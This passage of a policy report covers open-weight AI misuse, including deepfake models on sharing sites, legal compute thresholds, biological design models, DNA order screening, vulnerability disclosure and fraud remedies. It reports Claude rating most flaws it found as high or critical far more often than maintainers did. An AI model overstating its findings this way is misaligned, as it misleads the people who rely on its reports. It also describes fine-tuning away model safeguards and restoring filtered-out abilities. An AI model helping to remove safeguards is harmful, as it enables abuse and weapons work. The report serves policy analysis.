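Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. In some methods, the developer simulates an attack by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. Other methods disrupt the model's internal representation of a subject. Both types need far less computation than training a new model, so developers could keep using them during a pause.

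Methods for making models resist fine-tuning have not worked well so far. Their inventors often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these methods, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hiding knowledge in a trained model seems to be much easier than removing it.

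Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers reported choosing training data with safety in mind. None reported training their model to resist alteration, and only OpenAI reported testing, before releasing gpt-oss, what a hostile user could do by fine-tuning it. A company might do such work without publishing it, but then outsiders can't check it.

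Testing before release is probably the most useful of these steps for now. A developer can fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes and measure the result before deciding whether to publish the weights. It can also host the model first and watch how people misuse it. Both steps can reveal a reason to withhold the weights, though neither can prevent misuse once they are published.

### What model-sharing sites can do

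The easiest places to intervene on models already in circulation are the sites where people find them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. It found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Many seemed intended for making sexual images. A closer check of about 2,000 models across both sites found that 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

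Most were small add-ons to a general image model, made by fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to online guides, making one took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Removing the add-ons therefore can't stop a determined person from making a new one, but it does stop people who only know how to download them.

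Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but it applied the rule to the sample images on a model's page, not to what the model could produce. Hawkins and colleagues recommended clearer rules, proof of consent and bans for the most active uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 of the models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai and traced most of the demand for deepfakes to a small group of users.

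Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after its card processor stopped serving it. It cited the payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The site then deleted at least 50,000 of these models. Users had begun copying models before the deletions, and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Visitors to a separate website could look up which file was which (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

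Hugging Face could have caught many of those files. Civitai identifies each model by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and a reporter found the copies partly by searching for the hashes of deleted models. If sites shared lists of banned hashes, they could block exact copies automatically. Careful uploaders could get around this by changing a file slightly, which gives it a new hash, but copying thousands of models would take more work.

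Later studies confirm that deleting models has limited effect once copies exist. Requests and links for such tools rose briefly on the message board 4chan about two months after Civitai's removals, which *It Takes a Forum* (2026) treats as possible evidence that users had moved there. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual image models that 4chan users shared, nearly all through one archive site. Although 63% of the models on that archive had disappeared from their original host at least once, they could still be downloaded. The paper recommends that sites focus on stopping harmful models before they are published. Civitai's record with child abuse material suggests that this is possible. The company says it blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for such images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site for realistic pictures of children.

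None of these studies measured whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban. Losing the largest and most convenient source probably put off some casual users, while committed ones kept their files.

Hugging Face's moderation still had serious gaps in 2026. In July the campaign group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Because these tools run in a web page, Hugging Face can disable them or add filters, as with any hosted model,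 so the lack of moderation is harder to excuse than missing one file among millions.

Language models without safeguards are a harder case. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 others with labels such as "uncensored". A ban on all such models would be too broad, because novelists and security testers have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Sites could reasonably start by banning models whose descriptions advertise a crime and tools made for undressing people in photographs.

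### Payment firms, app stores and cloud providers

Pressure from payment firms has led model-sharing sites to restrict what they host, which criticism had not done. Civitai had to stop taking cards on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and its ban on models of real people followed that same month. A similar site, Tensor.Art, then restricted celebrity models and pornography in general (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Payment firms want to avoid trouble, so they may also push a site to drop lawful material, as the Tensor.Art case shows, and the people affected have no court or regulator to appeal to. Payment firms also have no leverage over free archives.

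App stores can remove an app that wraps a harmful model in a simple interface. This matters because many people who would use such an app would never install a model themselves. Removing the app does not affect websites or programs that people download from GitHub.

Cloud providers have the most influence over the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights alone need nine 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A provider can check the identity of anyone renting its hardware, respond to reports of abuse and close accounts. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, suggest that developers choose responsible compute providers, and a developer could use its licence to require the same standard of companies that host its model. Those companies can also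 run classifiers to detect misuse.

Checking what a customer does on rented chips is harder, since businesses rent them partly to keep their data private. The draft treaty would not solve this problem, because the 16 H100s it leaves unmonitored are enough to run DeepSeek-V3. People can also run smaller models without using the cloud.

### Who is legally responsible?

The main new AI laws cover large developers, and define "large" by computation, revenue or both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to have frameworks and report incidents promptly. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will also require independent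 audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, and stricter rules for those presumed to pose "systemic risk" because they took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train.

Suppose a student downloads gpt-oss-120B, fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests and posts the result online. The fine-tuning takes 10^20 FLOP, or about three days on one H100.

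| Law | Main test of size | Does it cover the student? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | No; even OpenAI's original run was about 20 times too small |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | No |
| EU AI Act | For someone altering a model: more than a third of the original training compute | No; the student used about 17,000 times too little |

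Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its legal provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120B, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about eight years, so almost nobody who fine-tunes a large model at home will become its provider.

OpenAI's duties for this model are also light. The model falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the EU exempts openly licensed models below that threshold from some documentation requirements. None of the four laws would require OpenAI or the student to prevent the alteration. The student could still be liable under ordinary criminal or civil law for any resulting harm, but enforcement usually has to wait until the harm has happened and the person responsible has been found.

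Regulating everyone who fine-tunes a model would be a mistake, because most are doing something harmless, such as teaching a model a language or a company's terminology, and no agency could supervise them all. Bommasani and colleagues say that a threshold should depend on the policy's purpose, and mention the number of users as an alternative to compute. It would make more sense to regulate the sites that distribute altered models, with duties that increase with the number of downloads. A site could then check a popular model's description and test what it does, without having to examine a student's experiment with five downloads.

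### The case for open weights and the case for limits

Some of the best evidence on AI safety depends on open weights, because outsiders can test a hosted model only in the ways its provider allows. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack them, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

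Users benefit too. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without letting an AI company keep its patients' records for 30 days. The volunteer software maintainer who can't get into OpenAI's most permissive programme can download a capable model and use it to look for software flaws. A downloaded model would have kept working through the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline. Open weights also let many firms compete to run the same model, and make it harder for a few companies or one government to control a technology that others rely on.

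The argument for limits is that attackers get the same independence from providers. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models stripped of their safeguards were "certainly problematic". His company sells protection against attacks, but the concern is sound because the best open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones. A developer also has to judge the risk before release, when it knows least about what later tools and fine-tuning will add.

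The two sides disagree most about marginal risk, meaning how much harm publishing a model's weights adds to what people could do anyway. It adds little if criminals can already get the same help from a hosted model by stealing an access key or spending a few hours on a jailbreak, but it could add a lot if hosted safeguards stop most people who would otherwise do serious harm. The answer probably differs by subject. Existing downloadable models are good enough for writing propaganda, so holding back another one would achieve almost nothing. For biological weapons, where a single success could kill many people, even a modest increase in the number of capable attackers would be hard to justify.

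This favours deciding on each release separately. A developer with an unreleased model that could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon should keep the weights private unless filtering removes that help and a serious attempt at fine-tuning fails to restore it. For less dangerous models, the benefits of openness usually outweigh the little harm that secrecy would prevent. A pause would also make waiting less of a disadvantage, since competitors could not train a much stronger model in the meantime. The developer could host the model for six months, give outside researchers early access to the weights and publish them if nothing alarming turned up.

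## What about small specialised models in biology?

Biologists also use specialised AI models, called biological design models, that predict how a protein or a stretch of DNA will behave, or propose new ones. University groups build most of the publicly documented models, usually with far less computation than a chatbot needs. A limit on large training runs would therefore leave almost all of them in use, and people could keep making more.

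### What the models do

DNA is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. Many genes are instructions for building proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. A design model learns from huge numbers of natural sequences, much as a language model learns from text.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that learned by predicting the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Evo 2 can estimate how probable any sequence is. To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the estimates with and without it. If the mutation makes the sequence much less probable, evolution has probably weeded out similar changes, which suggests the mutation is harmful. The model can also write new sequences one letter at a time.

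These abilities are useful in medicine. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to help classify variants with unknown effects in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes another model that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells and pointed to a possible treatment. The company Basecamp Research is using its EDEN models to develop cell and gene therapies.

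Biological design models are mainly tools for trained people, whereas a chatbot that explains biology can help a beginner. A design model returns a sequence or a score, so its user has to know what to ask for, how to judge the result and how to test it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that users could need less expertise as general-purpose AI plans the work and operates the tools. Chatbot safeguards also suit design models poorly, because they look for harmful requests in words, and a DNA sequence doesn't reveal what the user intends to do with it.

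### How much compute they need

The training compute of the largest biological models exceeds the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, and even the smaller version of Evo 2 exceeds the lower limit of 10^22. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports the training compute for ESM3, a protein model, and Basecamp Research reports it for EDEN. The Evo 2 figures are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb, counting each letter of DNA as a token.

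| Model | Works on | Training compute | A new run of this size under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned, by a margin of 7% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | About 1 × 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval |

Most biological models are much smaller. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and most models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion letters of DNA without asking permission.

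Compute is a poor measure of danger in this field. Training the larger Evo 2 model took about 220 times the treaty's lower compute threshold, but Brixi and colleagues had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) from its training data. When they tested the model on proteins from viruses that infect people, its predictions showed no correlation with how well the proteins worked. A far smaller model trained on those viruses could be more worrying.

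Data seems to limit these models more than compute does. Epoch AI reaches that conclusion, and *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the paper on EDEN, reports that data quality and diversity mattered as much as model size. A pause would still have some effect on the largest models. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest protein language models had recently been growing about 3.7-fold a year, and the treaty would stop that growth unless its technical body granted exceptions.

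A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a lower compute threshold for biology. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. This would have covered the larger Evo 2 model, even though its training data lacked viruses, but not a small model built specifically to study dangerous viruses. It would make more sense to choose which models to review based on their training data and capabilities.

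### How open and how protected they are

In 2025 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index of these tools. They found 1,131 tools and closely assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. According to Zakaria's summary, more than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source.

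The red tools make up 23% of the 57, but that share is a poor guide to biological AI in general, because the researchers picked the 57 for their advanced abilities. They also considered availability when scoring the tools, so openness itself may have raised some scores. Still, people in 76 countries developed the full set of 1,131 tools, which makes it difficult for any one government to regulate them.

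Epoch AI's survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have a documented safeguard, and more than half of the models with one are general chatbots. Excluding general chatbots, 1.4% have one, or about 17 models. Epoch AI used AI to extract most of the survey's data, but people checked every entry that reported a safeguard. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI count by Villalobos and Atanasov, found safeguards on fewer than 3% of some 360 models.

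Many of these models probably don't need a safeguard. A tool that predicts whether a heart drug will bind to its target, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone. Only 2.5% of the models have a documented risk assessment, which is more troubling because it means that for most of them there is no public sign that the developer checked for risks.

Developers share the weights of about 23% of the models, the code for running 58% and the training data for 46%. Because most of the models are small, someone with the code and data may be able to rebuild one even if its weights are private. Developers restrict only 3.8% to access through a programming interface, which makes it easiest to vet users.

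### Leaving out hazardous data

The developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of ESM3 removed certain virus sequences from the training data. The Evo 2 tests show that this can work, but as with filtered language models, anyone who has the weights can recover the lost ability through fine-tuning.

Doing so no longer takes an expert. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert using an AI coding agent restored abilities missing from Evo 2 in a weekend. The researchers think the altered model probably poses little risk, because other public biological models still outperform it. Since Evo 2 is among the largest such models, this is further evidence that a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

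Leaving data out is therefore a reasonable default for a model with public weights, since it has few drawbacks and may stop casual misuse. It should not be the main reason for deciding that a model is safe to release.

### Restricting the data itself

If people can restore a capability to a model only by finding the right data, governments and laboratories could make that data harder to get. Most biological data would stay public, and only a small set of new results, such as measurements of how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread, would go into a controlled database for approved researchers.

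This would do nothing about data that people have already copied. Registration alone is also a weak control. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, yet Epoch AI found 38 AI models trained on its data. These projects may all be legitimate, but anyone who can download a model trained on restricted data gets some of the benefit of that data, so the controls would have to cover such models as well.

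All living things share ancestors, so a model might learn about dangerous viruses from data on their harmless relatives. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that restricting virus data would achieve little if models can do this well. Evo 2's failure on human viruses suggests that they can't yet, but that is evidence from only one model.

### Admitting only vetted users

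Developers can also host a biological model and vet its users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a framework in which the developer assesses the risk of each tool, sets different levels of access and checks that users have a legitimate purpose. For example, the public might be able to use a model to predict whether a mutation causes disease, while only approved laboratories could use it to design viruses.

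Epoch AI uses a simple form of this for its own survey. It publishes the list of models but leaves out the details of their safeguards, which researchers can request.

For the few tools with worrying abilities, vetting users of a hosted service is a stronger safeguard than removing training data, because users never get the weights. But a university group may lack the money to run a service for years or the staff to check applicants. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that there are many developers in many countries, which makes voluntary rules less likely to succeed. Research funders could pay for a shared hosting service, but they would need to make sure it accepted scientists from small or poor institutions, who benefit most from free tools.

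### From a design to a real organism

Someone who wanted to cause harm with a biological design from a computer model would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make it, and would have to test whether it worked. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few beginners completed the main tasks, with or without a chatbot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, argued that studies of biological risk from AI were at an early stage and often speculative.

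These obstacles don't stop everyone. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, calls this a proof of concept and notes that the genome had only 11 genes. The researchers were specialists with a good laboratory, and they had to build the viruses to find out which designs worked. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong when applied to a lone beginner, but much weaker when applied to a trained team.

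Both groups usually need DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies. Those companies therefore have a chance to stop a dangerous project, whatever software produced the design.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Suppose that a university laboratory working on a vaccine orders a gene from a regulated virus. A careful supplier would handle the order like this:

1. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether the institution exists.
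2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares each stretch of the order with databases of known sequences, and flags any that match a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Under the US framework of 2024, the stretches were 200 letters long, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains.
3. **Human review.** A specialist examines the match. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, so some matches pose no known risk and the order can go ahead.
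4. **Legitimacy check.** If the match is a real concern, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and who will use it. The vaccine laboratory could show its research approvals and a record of similar work.
5. **Decision.** The supplier ships the order or refuses it, reports it to the authorities if it still looks suspicious, and keeps a record.

Checking the customer matters as much as the software, because the same gene can be routine in an order from a vaccine laboratory and alarming in one from a company that nobody can trace.

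### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Sequence comparison works best when a dangerous order resembles something already in the database. Design models can weaken this check by proposing a protein with a different sequence that might still do the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this weakness was. They used open source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

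Thousands of the variants got through the screening software. The researchers worked with its makers to update it before publishing the results. In a second test, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

The variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work if someone made them, so the 3% is not an attacker's chance of success. The 97% applies only to the sequences judged most dangerous, and only to tools that received the update. The update offers no protection at a supplier that doesn't screen.

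Harmful proteins that resemble nothing in the database are a harder problem. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. To catch them, screening software would have to estimate what a protein does from its sequence, and design models may help with that.

Google DeepMind's prototype, SynthID Bio, adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without making them work less well, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could use the watermark to tell that an order came from a particular AI tool. This would help only with tools whose developers add the watermark, so a missing watermark wouldn't show that an order was safe.

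### What the law requires in late 2026

US suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy with penalties, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

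The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

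The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. A supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. Scientists quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, point to others:

- Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a customer could spread purchases over several suppliers, so that no single order looks dangerous.
- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.
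- Drew Endy of Stanford calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could close the largest gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Major US suppliers support a rule for the whole market, partly because companies that pay for screening now compete with others that don't. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined version of the House and Senate bills early in 2027.

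The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, which asks suppliers to check orders and customers but has no legal force. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty in the European Union, but the European Parliament and the member states must still approve it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

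Screening coverage is still far from complete. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Governments don't need a pause on AI to reach the target, and a pause would not make it less urgent, because the tools that produced Wittmann and colleagues' 75,000 variants are already public.

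## Can misuse be stopped outside the AI system?

DNA screening works whichever AI model designed the sequence, and software maintainers, banks and websites have similar opportunities to stop other kinds of misuse. These defences don't depend on the AI company's cooperation, so they can work even when the attacker uses a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call such measures adaptation. They divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, the attempt succeeds, and further damage follows. Limits on training and safeguards inside models act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three:

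- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy reduces the damage once an attempt has succeeded.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to trick one particular person into giving access to a company's systems. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a thief (remedy). Punishment comes after the crime but counts as avoidance, because the threat of it deters people beforehand.

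The table applies the scheme to three kinds of misuse that existing AI already makes easier.

| Misuse | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Prosecute attackers | Repair flaws before attackers use them | Backups, spare systems, compensation |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faked video | Block calls and texts from false numbers | Call-back checks, payment delays | Reimburse victims |
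| Sexual images made without consent | Criminal penalties | Block known images when someone uploads them | Remove images on request |

### From finding a software flaw to installing the repair

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or take control. Defenders try to get a repair onto people's machines before that happens, which takes five steps:

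1. A person or an AI model finds a possible flaw.
2. Someone checks that it is real, serious and not already known.
3. The finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write and release a repair, called a patch.
5. Everyone who runs the program installs the patch.

AI has made the first step, finding software flaws, much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 as of 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws it sees to AI-assisted searching. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October.

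Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck estimates the share at about 1.4% and says it has been stable. But the total has doubled, so the number in use has too, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 so far in 2026. The US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks has grown more slowly: researchers at Cisco's Talos unit found that additions to it rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. The two lists use different criteria, so the true increase is uncertain, but by either measure defenders have more urgent repairs to make than they did a year ago.

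### Where repairs get stuck

The later steps have not kept up. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic (2026), which has used Claude models to search open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and also gives partner organisations access to Mythos models so they can check their own software.

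| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The first bottleneck is checking, as outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws. Anthropic sent maintainers just 1,862 reports after this review, and says many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported because it and the firms lack the capacity. It sent the other 3,225 reports without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

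The second blockage is repair. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied its figures from the same page. But over those five months maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched only 532 more flaws, so the backlog got much longer.

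VulnCheck gives a harsher account. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

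The figure of 15 is probably much too low. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. By November it listed 629, an increase of 208 over the same two months. The dashboard counts every patch that Anthropic knows of, including those from maintainers who never answered, whereas the ledger seems slower to mark findings as fixed. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its tone, but its basic complaint holds, because even by Anthropic's figures maintainers have yet to patch seven of every eight flaws reported to them.

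Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that a vast number of other programs rely on, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% is consistent with this because it covers only the findings they reviewed and includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

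Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a small search for flaws, verifies each one, and sends the maintainer evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are KIberblick's own, and 15 projects are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that people are the bottleneck. AI companies could pay for more reviewers and for maintainers' time, since finding flaws faster achieves little if nobody can act on them.

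### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic had not answered VulnCheck's criticism when Poireault's article appeared on 11 November. Five days later the company shortened its disclosure deadlines, without mentioning VulnCheck. A finder normally keeps a flaw secret for a set period so that the maintainers can fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Flaws in critical infrastructure and other slow-to-update software can be kept secret for longer, and the rule does not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

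Anthropic reasons that another model will soon find any flaw that one model can find, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. VulnCheck's figures support this, although VulnCheck uses them as a criticism. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Some of those must be flaws that other people found independently, and attackers can search the same code.

Anthropic risks publishing flaws that nobody has patched. A large company can move staff onto an urgent repair, but a volunteer with a day job may not be able to finish one within the 30-day deadline. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a workaround where possible and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. Those promises matter more than the deadline, because a deadline without help would mostly benefit attackers, who would know when to expect details of unpatched flaws.

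### Installing patches and surviving attacks

A patch protects only the people who install it. Phones and web browsers largely update themselves, but a hospital may have to test an update on medical equipment first, and some industrial machines run for years without an update. Flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to the rating firm Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. In one of the breaches Anthropic described in September, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

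Organisations can't install every security patch at once, so they have to choose which flaws to fix first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends ranking flaws by whether attackers are using them, how exposed the affected machine is and what the business would lose, instead of by a general severity score. Attackers use about 1.4% of flaws, so good ranking could save a security team most of its work, as long as the information about attacks is current.

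Some attacks will still succeed, so remedies matter. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, infrastructure that doesn't all depend on one system, and drills for restarting a power grid. These measures help with failures from any cause, including storms. They help much less with data theft, because a political party can restore its website from a backup but can't undo the exposure of its members' opinions.

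### Stopping a payment

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after joining a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

A call-back check could have prevented this. The worker would have ended the call and rung the finance director on a number already in the company's records. This works however convincing the fake is, because nobody has to judge a face or a voice. Families can do the same when a relative seems to be calling for money. The check takes a few minutes, and it fails mainly when the victim uses a number the fraudster supplied or feels too rushed to call back. Companies can guard against rushing by requiring two people to approve any large payment to a new account. There are no good national figures on the effect of call-backs, because nobody records the frauds they prevent.

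Banks can also delay payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to contact the customer and the customer time to think, but it can also hold up a house purchase, so banks have to use it selectively. Singapore goes further. Since July 2025, its police have been able to restrict the bank transactions of victims who refuse to believe a warning, for up to 30 days at a time. That is a serious intrusion, but call-backs and warnings do little for someone who has trusted a false investment adviser for months.

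AI can also help spot suspicious payments. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case reported by the company that sells the model, so it shows that AI can help stop fraud but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Who pays when fraud succeeds

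Britain has the clearest test of reimbursement. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This split is the best part of the rule, because the receiving bank let a criminal open an account and usually paid very little before the change.

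Victims are clearly better off, since banks have returned nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in eligible cases. The effect on fraud itself is less clear. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported that losses to this kind of fraud rose 12% from a year earlier to £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, although the number of cases fell by 8%. Those figures don't show what would have happened without the rule, but they suggest that repaying victims is a remedy, as the scheme would classify it, and that any effect on the number of attempts will come slowly as banks tighten their checks.

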